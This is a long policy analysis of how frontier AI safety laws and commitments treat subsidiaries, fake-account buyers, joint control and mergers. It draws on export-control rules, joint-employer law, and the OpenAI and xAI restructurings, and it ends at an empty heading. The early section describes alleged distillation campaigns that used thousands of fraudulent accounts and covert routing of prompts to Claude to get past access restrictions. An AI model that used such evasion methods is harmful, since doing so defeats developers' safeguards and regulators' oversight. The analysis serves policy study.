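Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns buyers. In July, the *Financial Times* found that OpenAI and Google were supplying advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and OpenAI and Google both confirmed this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the "1260H" list, the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military.

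The sales were lawful, and neither the list nor export controls treated the subsidiary as its parent. The list mainly restricts what the Department of Defense may buy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Export controls target particular companies and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

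The fullest summary of the companies' replies is in Ukrainian, in InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026):

- OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, but it lets Chinese-owned firms use them in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation. It doesn't treat a company's origin as decisive on its own. In June it cut off users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, and it informed the US authorities.
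- Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. It concedes that limits based on geography are easy to get around.
- Anthropic bars Chinese companies, and their offices abroad, from its leading models. It admits that the ban is hard to enforce, and in early July it started closing off the workarounds that customers had been using.

As far as these reports show, the subsidiaries hid nothing. OpenAI and Google knew who their customers were, and their policies allowed the sales. That knowledge was useful to OpenAI, because it could suspend "Alibaba-affiliated" users only if it could identify them.

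### The Alibaba accounts

Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba concerns customers who allegedly did hide their identity. On 10 June 2026 it wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the letter, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June for the purpose of distillation.

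That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy office worker could easily match that, so a per-account usage limit would not have caught it. Anthropic would have had to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike.

Anthropic had seen smaller campaigns before. Its February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic attributes to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September the total for Alibaba had grown to 151 million queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

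Anthropic also describes something close to a hidden resale. According to Anthropic, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Chinese labs sent their own customers' prompts to Claude through fake accounts and passed off the answers as their own. The customers, some of whom sent sensitive military and government data, didn't know they were using Claude, and Anthropic didn't know it was serving them. If Claude had harmed one of these customers, the complaint would have gone to the Chinese lab, which had no duty to report it to anyone in New York.

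Even when the name on an account is genuine, someone else may be using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who stole a business's access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models and was asking Washington for help. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common across the industry and that the allegations are meant to hold China back. China's commerce ministry rejected similar American accusations against Moonshot, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press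 Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026).

Tian's point is true but doesn't answer the charge, because Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users in the same month, which gives the allegation some outside support, though OpenAI also competes with Alibaba.

None of this triggers a report under the state frontier laws. New York's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, but the operators only queried the model and kept its answers, without accessing the weights. If they trained a model on those answers, it would probably lack the original's safeguards, as Anthropic warns, and any harm would come from a model that Anthropic hadn't trained and had no duty to report on. Export controls didn't cover the practice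 either, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Rules that follow ownership

One countermeasure is to treat a subsidiary like its parent company. Anthropic did this in September 2025, after finding that Chinese companies were reaching its services through subsidiaries in other countries. Its terms now exclude any company whose ownership subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China, no matter where the company operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places.

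The US Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for export controls in the same month. Its Entity List and a few related lists name foreign companies that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The Affiliates Rule, often called the 50% rule, extends those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly, so two listed owners with 25% each are enough.

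The rule was in force for about six weeks before Commerce suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. In November 2026 the department extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as a sign that the truce is holding. As of December 2026 the rule remains suspended, and the bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, has not yet considered the public's comments on it.

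An example shows how the two rules count ownership. Suppose Buyer is a Chinese company on the Entity List, and Unit is a company in Singapore that wants something Buyer can't get. Holding is another company outside China. Outsiders unrelated to Buyer own whatever Buyer doesn't.

| Who owns Unit | Buyer's share when stakes are multiplied | Affiliates Rule, if in force | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
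| Buyer 100% | 100% | Covered | Covered |
| Buyer 50%, outsiders 50% | 50% | Covered | Covered only if Buyer controls Unit |
| Buyer 49%, outsiders 51% | 49% | Not covered | Covered only if Buyer controls Unit |
| Holding 60%, outsiders 40%; Buyer owns 60% of Holding | 36% | Covered | Probably covered, because Buyer controls Holding and Holding controls Unit |
| Buyer 49%, Holding 51%; Buyer owns 49% of Holding | 74% | Not covered | Probably covered |

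The last two rows look backwards because the Affiliates Rule works one layer at a time. When Buyer owns 60% of Holding, Holding itself becomes a restricted company, so its whole 60% stake in Unit counts, even though Buyer's economic share of Unit is only 36%. When Buyer owns 49% of Holding, that stake doesn't make Holding restricted, so only Buyer's direct 49% of Unit counts and Holding's 51% doesn't, even though Buyer's share of Unit's profits is about 74% (49% plus 49% of 51%).

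An exporter can't entirely ignore a 49% stake, because the rule treats a large minority holding by a listed company as a warning sign that calls for more checks. An exporter that knows of a listed owner but can't find out the percentage needs a licence. But a company that is careful with its paperwork could still avoid much of the rule with structures like the last one.

The same arithmetic applies on the developer's side, with Parent in Buyer's place and Lab in Unit's. A frontier law that defined control as 50% ownership and counted it layer by layer would let Parent take 74% of Lab's profits without being its affiliate. An advantage of leaving "control" undefined, as the present state laws do, is that a court is free to ask who really runs Holding.

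Bringing back the Affiliates Rule wouldn't stop the Singapore sales. The rule uses Commerce's lists and some names from the Treasury's sanctions list, but not the Pentagon's 1260H list. Commerce also hasn't traditionally treated the use of software on someone else's server as an export. The Atlantic Council therefore wants the rule expanded as well as applied.

Commerce has gone further with chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. So the Singapore arm of a Chinese company may now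 struggle to rent large amounts of computing power to train a model, but it can still buy access to one that OpenAI has trained.

Ownership rules also depend on customers giving their real names. Anthropic had the strictest policy of the three developers from September 2025, but the largest campaign it had reported came the following spring. A company that creates 25,000 fake accounts would probably lie on an ownership form too. In June 2026 Commerce restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, out of concern about military intelligence users in China and elsewhere, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. That suggests it couldn't reliably tell which customers it was allowed to serve.

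### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that spyware shows how companies can evade controls based on names and countries. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a common list of arms and sensitive technologies whose export its members control. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. The think tank's Mythical Beasts project, which maps the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to get around any one country's restrictions. After export controls restricted QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, it set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers.

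The think tank proposes regulating the whole market of subsidiaries, resellers and investors instead of pursuing one firm at a time. Checks on who owns each buyer would apply all the way down the chain of AI resellers, and regulators would track individual officers and owners from company to company. In the earlier example, the platform and the reseller would both have to find out who owns the paint company. That would help keep a restricted firm out, but it wouldn't make anyone report an incident.

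The comparison runs together two kinds of evasion. QuaDream was a seller escaping controls on itself. The Singapore subsidiaries and the alleged Alibaba accounts were buyers, getting around limits on what they could obtain. When a buyer does this, the developer hasn't escaped anything, because the state frontier laws don't require it to know who its customers are. (A large developer that promised in its framework to screen customers would have to keep the promise, which is a reason to word it carefully.)

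The two kinds also differ in who has a reason to reveal them. Anthropic wanted to catch the fake accounts, searched its own logs, and told the Senate what it found. A developer dodging its own duties would have the same logs but a strong reason to keep them private. The buyer cases are good evidence that companies will use subsidiaries and false names to get something valuable that a rule denies them, but they provide little evidence of how often developers do the same or how easily a regulator would find out.

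QuaDream is the closer precedent, but its method would work less well for Lab. Israel's export controls depended on where the seller was, while the frontier laws depend on who trained the model and, in New York, on whether it is available there. If Parent moved Lab to Singapore and kept selling to New Yorkers, Lab would still be a large frontier developer. The EU AI Act likewise covers providers wherever they are based, and it requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU before selling a general-purpose model there.

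New York could fine Lab $1 million, but it would then have to collect from a company with no American assets. Seller, which would still be in New York taking the customers' payments, would owe nothing.

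## When two separate firms share control: the joint-employer test

The joint-employer test applies to companies that really are separate, such as Lab and an unrelated cloud platform. A court asks whether both companies control the same workers. If they do, both owe those workers an employer's duties.

In *NLRB v. Browning-Ferris Industries of Pennsylvania* (1982), the Third Circuit distinguished this test from the single-employer test. Joint employers are "what they appear to be", independent companies that have chosen to share some decisions about a group of workers. They don't need a common owner, and their joint responsibility covers only the workers they share. For example, a warehouse that jointly employs 20 agency workers doesn't become the employer of the agency's other workers.

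Most disputes involve one of these arrangements:

- Staffing agencies: an agency hires and pays a worker, then sends her to a client whose managers tell her what to do.
- Subcontractors: a builder hands the drywall to a smaller firm, whose crew may end up following the builder's foremen.
- Franchises: a franchisee owns and runs a restaurant or hotel under the franchisor's brand and standards. Franchisors often escape liability. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that Domino's was not liable for alleged harassment by a franchisee's supervisor, because its detailed operating standards didn't give it a general say over hiring, supervision and discipline.

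### The labour board's reversals

The hard cases involve two weaker kinds of control. Reserved control is a power that a company has under its contract but has never used, such as a right to reject any worker a staffing agency sends. Indirect control is control through the other company, as when a client gives orders to the agency's supervisor, who passes them on. The National Labor Relations Board has changed its position on both more than once.

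| Step | Is reserved control enough by itself? | Is indirect control enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 Browning-Ferris decision | Not decided | Not decided |
| Board decisions by 2002 | No | No |
| 2015 Browning-Ferris decision | It can be | It can be |
| 2018 court review | Relevant, but the court left this open | Relevant, but the court left this open |
| 2020 rule | No | No |
| 2023 rule, which never took effect | Yes | Yes |
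| Late 2026 | No, the 2020 rule applies | No, the 2020 rule applies |

In the 1982 case, a waste company used drivers employed by truck brokers. The company set their hours, wrote the rules for its site and shared the power to hire and fire them, so the court did not need to consider unused powers. Over the next twenty years, the Board read the decision more and more narrowly, until the Board required "direct and immediate" control.

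The 2015 decision concerned another Browning-Ferris company, which ran a recycling plant in California. A staffing agency, Leadpoint, supplied about 240 workers to sort the waste. Browning-Ferris didn't pay them, but its contract barred Leadpoint from paying them more than Browning-Ferris's own staff earned for similar work. Browning-Ferris could also reject any of the workers, and it controlled the speed of the conveyor belts. The Board held, by three votes to two, that Browning-Ferris was a joint employer. The practical argument for this result is that a union bargaining only with Leadpoint could not have won a raise above the cap.

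In 2018 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, partly upheld the decision. It agreed that reserved and indirect control both count as evidence. But it sent the case back because the Board had not separated control over the workers from the ordinary terms on which one company buys services from another. For example, a client that sets a deadline affects how hard the contractor's staff work, but doing so doesn't make it their employer.

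The 2020 rule, which the National Labor Relations Board's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) reprints, went further. A joint employer must "possess and exercise" substantial direct and immediate control over at least one of eight matters, which are wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. Reserved or indirect control counts only as support for evidence of direct control. The rule also gives examples of where direct control begins:

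- A client that sets the agency workers' pay rate has direct control over wages. One that agrees to reimburse the agency's wage costs plus a fee does not.
- A client that decides to dismiss a worker has direct control over discharge. One that complains about the worker, or refuses to let her keep working under the contract, does not.
- A client that tells workers how to do a job has direct control over supervision. One that tells them only what to do, and where and when, does not.

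Control that a company uses only occasionally isn't "substantial". *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action* (James and Blakely, 2026) advises businesses that clients benefit under the rule if they leave daily decisions about workers to the direct employer and limit themselves to setting objectives and performance standards. A company can follow that advice and keep most of its influence, since a contractor that depends on one client will usually act on that client's complaints.

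The Board's 2023 rule would have brought back the wider approach. In March 2024 a federal judge in Texas, J. Campbell Barker, struck it down before it took effect, objecting that nearly every contract for outside labour affects some term of the workers' employment at least indirectly. The Board restored the 2020 text in February 2026 and said it was only carrying out Barker's order. One member, Prouty, agreed but noted that he thinks the 2020 standard is wrong.

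The Service Employees International Union is challenging the 2020 rule in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a reserved right to control workers should be enough to make a firm a joint employer, according to *NLRB Formalizes Joint Employer Rule* (Eskenazi, Stern and Goyal). The court might not decide that question if it accepts a business coalition's argument, summarised by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), that the union should have started in a district court. The Board is unlikely to widen the test soon, because it has a Republican majority. In September 2026 that majority overturned a Biden-era precedent on employee discipline, as Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) reports.

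A legislature that borrowed the joint-employer test for AI would therefore have to specify which version it meant, because a phrase like "shares control" would lead to the same dispute.

### Wage law's wider definition

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which covers minimum wages and overtime, uses broader language. Under the Act, to "employ" someone includes "to suffer or permit to work", and each joint employer is liable for the full amount of any unpaid wages.

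The Supreme Court applied that definition in *Rutherford Food v. McComb* (1947). A slaughterhouse had hired an experienced meat boner under a contract that gave him complete control over the rest of his crew. The Court held that the slaughterhouse still employed the crew. The crew worked on its premises with its equipment, its manager supervised them closely, and when one lead boner left, another took over the contract with little change. The case was mainly about whether the boners were employees or independent contractors, as the Department of Labor's *Joint Employer Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) points out, but courts have used it ever since to decide whether a worker has two employers.

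Federal appeals courts have turned *Rutherford* and later cases into different lists of factors:

- *Bonnette* (Ninth Circuit, 1983) involved home care workers whom disabled and elderly people employed under a California welfare programme. The court asked whether the state and its counties had the power to hire and fire the workers, supervised their schedules or conditions, set their pay, and kept their employment records. It held that they were joint employers.
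- *Zheng v. Liberty Apparel* (Second Circuit, 2003) involved garment workers in New York's Chinatown whose employers did the final stitching for Liberty, a clothing company. The court asked whether the work took place on Liberty's premises with its equipment, whether the contractors could move as a unit to other clients, whether the stitching was an integral step in Liberty's production, whether one contractor could replace another without material change, how closely Liberty supervised the work, and whether the workers worked mainly for Liberty.
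- *Salinas v. Commercial Interiors* (Fourth Circuit, 2017) involved drywall installers. The court asked whether the two companies shared power over supervision, and over hiring, firing and terms of work; how lasting their relationship was; whether they had common ownership or management; who controlled the worksite; and who handled things like payroll and tools. The companies were joint employers unless they were "completely disassociated" with respect to the workers.

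The choice of factors can decide a case. In *Zheng*, the trial judge used the *Bonnette* factors, which concern who makes personnel decisions. Liberty neither hired the workers nor set their pay, and the judge ruled in its favor. The appeals court sent the case back with its own longer list, which concerns how dependent the smaller firm is on the larger one, and a jury found that Liberty was a joint employer.

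The Department of Labor tried to impose a narrow national test in January 2020. The test kept *Bonnette*'s factors but required the company to have actually used some of its control. A federal court in New York threw out most of the rule the same year, partly because it found that a test limited to control conflicted with the act's broad definition. The department repealed the rest in 2021 and had no rule for several years.

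In April 2026 it proposed a new one, and public comments closed on 22 June. The proposal again gives the four factors the most weight, but it also allows evidence that the worker depends economically on the second company. A right to control workers counts even if the company doesn't use it, though it counts for less than control the company exercises. For example, an office park would not be its cleaners' employer if it had a contractual right to supervise them but never did so and never set their pay.

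Under the proposal, whether a company has indirect control depends on whether the other company could refuse its requests. In one example, a restaurant asks a cleaning company to dismiss two workers. The cleaning company dismisses only one, so it made the decision itself. In another example, the cleaning company agrees to every such request without question, and this repeated compliance helps make the restaurant a joint employer.

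### Laws that skip the question of control

Some legislatures have made client businesses liable without requiring proof that they control the workers. California's Labor Code section 2810.3, in force since 2015, covers a business that gets workers from a labour contractor to do its regular work on its premises. The business shares liability for the workers' unpaid wages and for any failure to carry workers' compensation insurance. Businesses with fewer than 25 workers are exempt, as are those using five or fewer supplied workers at a time. A worker must notify the business at least 30 days before suing.

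A warehouse that uses 30 agency packers is therefore liable if the agency doesn't pay them, even if the agency's supervisors run every shift. The workers can't sign this protection away, but the warehouse can require the agency to reimburse it by contract. New York adopted a similar rule for construction in 2021, making the main contractor liable for the wages its subcontractors owe.

These laws are easy to apply because a court needs to know only who supplied workers to whom. They also give the client a reason to choose contractors that pay their staff, and to check that they do. They work partly because the duty is to pay money, and a client can pay another firm's wages as easily as its own.

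### Parent, Tuner and Seller as strangers

Suppose Lab is independent and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Parent, which has $3 billion in revenue, rents chips to Lab and stores the model. Tuner adapts the model for hospitals, and Seller sells access to it under its own brand. None of the four owns shares in another.

Under the state frontier laws, Lab is a frontier developer with no revenue, so it has the lighter duties and faces no fine. The other companies have no duties. A joint-developer rule could change this even if the companies had no ownership link. If Parent counted as a developer of the model, its own revenue would make it a large developer.

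None of the three state laws has such a rule, and a court couldn't easily find one in their wording. The phrase "trained, or initiated the training of" is much narrower than employment law's "suffer or permit", whose AI equivalent would cover any company that let a model train on its machines. New York's and Illinois's references to persons "acting in concert" offer some basis for a rule, but probably not for companies dealing at arm's length. The rule would therefore almost certainly need new legislation.

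As in the adapted single-employer test, its list of essential decisions would concern the model instead of the staff. Four powers matter most once a model exists:

| | Parent | Tuner | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Could alter the files on its machines, but has no right to | Yes, in its own copy | No |
| Remove safeguards | No, unless it runs the filters | Yes, by further training | Only safeguards it added itself |
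| Stop access | For everyone, by cutting Lab off | For its own version | For its own customers |
| Veto a release | Only if its contract says so | Only for its own version | No, though it can refuse to sell the model |

A rule modelled on the Board's 2020 standard would not reach Parent, which has never used any of these powers. But it might reach Seller, which closes customers' accounts every week, because direct control of one essential matter can be enough under the Board's rule. That would be odd, since Seller has the least power of the three over the model. To avoid this, the list would have to refer to access to the model as a whole, so that shutting out one customer didn't count.

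Tuner's position depends on how it got the model. If it downloaded the weights, it alone controls its version, so the two firms share no control and would not meet a joint test. If it uses a fine-tuning service that Lab runs, Tuner picks the training examples and decides whether to offer the result, while Lab can screen the examples, do the training on machines it controls and delete the adapted model. Each firm exercises direct control over the same model, so both would qualify even under the narrow standard.

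Under the department's family leave rules, every joint employer must count the shared workers when checking whether it has reached the law's threshold. Frontier law could count computing power the same way. If Lab pretrained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then trained it jointly with Tuner for another 2 × 10^25, each firm would count the full 1.1 × 10^26. Both would then be frontier developers, although they have no common owner.

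Joint employers don't have to share every duty equally. Under the family leave rules, the "primary" employer, often the staffing agency, gives the required notices and provides the leave, while the other has a smaller role. Under the federal law protecting migrant farm workers, either joint employer can carry out a duty for both, but both are liable if neither does. A frontier law could likewise require Lab to write one safety framework for both firms and hold Parent liable only if Lab fails to produce one.

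A rule modelled on section 2810.3 might instead make any company that sells access to a frontier model as part of its regular business share the developer's liability for fines, with an exemption for small firms. Seller would be covered, but Parent would be covered only if it also sold access to the model. Nobody would need to investigate who controlled what, and Seller would have a reason to ask for Lab's published framework before signing a contract.

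The weakness is that most frontier duties aren't payments. Seller can pay Lab's fine, but it can't test Lab's model for dangerous capabilities or write a framework for weights it has never held. Sharing liability this way would encourage sellers to choose compliant developers, but the state would still have no one else who could do the developer's work. Incident reporting is the exception, because Seller could report an accident directly.

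### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how extensive a cloud partner's powers can be. Microsoft's large stake means the two companies aren't entirely independent, but a joint-developer test would depend on their powers over the models rather than on shareholding.

- Weights: the companies announced in October 2025 that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. By their account, the rights Microsoft retained covered model weights and fine-tuning code.
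- Safeguards: on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, customers who want to switch off the content filters around OpenAI's models have had to apply to Microsoft, which decides whom to approve.
- Access: Microsoft can suspend an Azure customer without asking OpenAI.
- Release: OpenAI said in 2023 that a joint Deployment Safety Board had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of capability.

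The joint board shows how a shared veto can fail. *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft disputed this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. A skipped veto is weak evidence that the companies shared decisions about releases if the test counts only exercised control, but good evidence if it counts reserved control. Under the second test, skipping the veto is also a breach that both companies should have to explain.

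These are short public descriptions of a much longer agreement, and the companies have revised their relationship several times. But Microsoft's decisions about filters look direct and regular, so even under the narrowest standard it would probably be a joint developer of the versions on Azure. Parent, as a company that only rents out chips, would not be.

### Would every cloud provider be responsible?

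The main objection to a broader test is that every cloud provider has some power over every model on its machines. It stores the weights, and its standard terms let it suspend customers who break the law or don't pay. If a reserved power were enough, a large provider would be a joint developer of every frontier model its customers trained. It might respond by inspecting their work, which they want to keep secret, or by refusing small labs whose compliance it couldn't judge. Barker made essentially the same complaint about the 2023 labour rule.

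The D.C. Circuit's distinction resolves much of this problem. A joint-developer rule could count only powers over a specific model and exclude general terms that a provider offers to all customers. A right to suspend any customer for fraud would be excluded because it is an ordinary term of selling computing power, which applies whether the customer trains models or stores payroll records. A right to approve the release of a particular model, or to retrain it, would count.

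The *Zheng* factors also separate the cases. If Lab trains on chips rented from Parent, the "premises and equipment" factor points to Parent. But if Lab can move to another cloud, has other customers, and makes a model that Parent's products don't use, the other factors point away. If Lab can train only with Parent, and Parent builds its main products on Lab's models, nearly all the factors point to Parent. Regulators would have to look at each relationship, but there wouldn't be many because there are so few frontier developers.

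One part of the labour test would work badly for frontier AI. Under the department's 2026 proposal, contractually requiring another firm to meet health and safety standards doesn't make joint employment more or less likely, and neither does enforcing the requirement. That makes sense for wages, because a company can insist on safe working conditions without becoming responsible for the other firm's pay. But frontier AI law is about safety, so the same exclusion would remove the most important evidence of control. If Parent's staff decided whether Lab's test results were good enough for release, Parent could describe that as enforcing a safety standard. The rule would need to exclude only general requirements, such as a promise to follow the law, and still count decisions about a particular model.

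As with the single-employer test, the harder problem is that companies might weaken useful safety checks to avoid responsibility. If holding a veto is enough to make Parent responsible, Parent may give it up. If Parent is responsible only when it uses the veto, it may keep it but hesitate in the one case where it should step in. The Board's requirement of regular use suits safety checks especially poorly, because an emergency shutdown power is valuable even if nobody ever needs to use it.

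Matching each company's duties to its powers would reduce both problems. A company that could retrain the model or loosen its safeguards would have to test whatever it changed, and one that only stored the weights would have to keep them secure. A company whose only power was to block a release could have a small duty, such as telling the regulator if it learned of a serious danger and Lab went ahead anyway. Parent would probably accept a duty that light rather than give up its veto.

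## When the company that owes the duty is sold, merged or replaced

Parent could also obtain Lab's model by buying all of Lab's shares, merging Lab into itself, buying only the model, or licensing the model and hiring the people who built it. The form of the deal largely determines what happens to Lab's safety duties. After a share sale, Lab is still the same legal person, so it keeps whatever duties it had. The other deals can leave the model with a company that didn't train it and has made no promises about it.

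### Whom the voluntary promises bind

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 are promises by "the above organisations", meaning the companies named at the top. AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), doesn't define "organisation" or mention subsidiaries, acquired labs, parents or successors. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind", but AGORA's copy has only "Google". The signatories also include Samsung Electronics, which is one company in a much larger group, and Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.ai. Four more companies, including Nvidia, signed in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

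Each signatory promises to develop and deploy "their" frontier models responsibly, so a signatory that buys a lab seems to bring the lab's models under its own promise. But if a non-signatory buys a signatory, only the acquired company has made the promise, and the new parent could have another subsidiary train the next model. A court is unlikely to rule on this because the commitments aren't legally binding. A signatory may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

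The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it is tied to a law, the AI Act. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) places the commitments on "Signatories", and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the person who signs must have authority to bind the provider. A signatory can withdraw at any time. It then still owes the AI Act's duties, but it has to prove compliance in some other way and may face more requests for information. The same would apply to a buyer that hadn't signed. Losing the signature in a takeover would therefore make the regulator's work somewhat less convenient, but the underlying duty would remain as long as somebody is still the model's provider.

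A change of owner doesn't by itself require a signatory to reassess its safety framework. The Code requires a reassessment every 12 months, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. The three examples of such grounds that Samwald and colleagues give concern development methods, serious incidents and changes in a model's risks. A merger that broke up the safety team could well trigger an early reassessment, but one that only changed the shareholders would not.

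Companies' own frameworks are usually narrower still. xAI's framework of 30 June 2026 identifies the company as "xAI LLC", a single legal person (xAI, 2026). The state laws make these frameworks enforceable, but only against the developer that wrote them, and the developer can change its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. A new parent that found a subsidiary's framework too strict could therefore legally have it loosened.

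Some companies make it harder for a new owner to change their safety framework. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board could change the policy only after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that also appoints directors. But Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and a buyer of the whole company would have that supermajority.

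### OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. It first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), but dropped that plan after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In October 2025, after both agreed not to object, OpenAI turned the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit still controls (Fortune, 2025). Directors of this type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit.

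OpenAI's restructuring strengthened its safety commitments on paper. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the new company's board. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

These terms also address corporate structure more carefully than the Seoul commitments do. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee's remit covers the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", so it would include a new subsidiary that trained models. The nonprofit must approve any sale of the business or of its material assets, which would presumably include a frontier model. It must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

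The agreement does much less to bind a buyer. Its terms apply only to the nonprofit and the attorney general. The new company's obligations come from its own charter and a separate contract that in effect gives the committee a right of approval over safety matters. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. If it did, the attorney general would have three weeks to look for grounds to sue, but nothing in the agreement requires a new owner to keep the committee's powers.

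Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It judged the outcome substantially better than that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The attorneys general could extract those concessions because they supervise charities. No official would have the same power to set conditions if an ordinary company such as Lab reorganised.

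### xAI, X and SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed structure repeatedly since it signed at Seoul. In March 2025 it bought X, Musk's social network, in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to Fortune (2026). xAI had published a draft safety framework the month before and promised a revised one within three months. It missed that date and published in August. The merger happened during the delay, which is not evidence that it caused it.

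In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that Musk had kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary instead of combining the two companies. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) lists three advantages of this structure: xAI's shareholders could defer tax, xAI didn't have to repay billions of dollars of debt early, and SpaceX didn't take on xAI's legal liabilities. Lawyers call the structure a triangular merger and say it is common. The article doesn't mention safety commitments, and there is no reason to think they influenced the choice of structure.

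xAI's framework of December 2025 stated that it complied with California's law. After xAI merged with SpaceX, the duty to follow the framework remained with xAI and didn't extend to SpaceX. The merger probably didn't change xAI's status as a large frontier developer, because Musk controlled both companies beforehand and they were already affiliates.

xAI's lenders had taken more care over a change of owner than anyone had over its safety promises. Bond contracts often require early repayment if the borrower changes hands, and the structure ensured that this didn't happen. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code has a comparable clause, so a signatory's new owner doesn't have to confirm the promises or even announce that it is dropping them.

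After that it becomes difficult to say which company is which:

- On 6 May 2026 Musk said that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become SpaceXAI, as Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reports.
- On 30 June the new framework still came from xAI LLC.
- On 4 October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).
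- SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 October, are a contract with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company.
- The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatory of the safety chapter as xAI.

If SpaceXAI LLC is xAI LLC under a new name, it still owes the same duties, because a company keeps its obligations when it changes its name. If xAI LLC merged into another company, the surviving company took on its duties by law. If SpaceXAI LLC is a separate company that only received xAI's business, it would owe xAI's duties only under a contract or one of the doctrines below. The names alone don't show which of these happened. A regulator could ask, but a member of the public checking whether a signatory has kept its commitments would struggle to work out which company the signatory is.

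### Microsoft and Inflection

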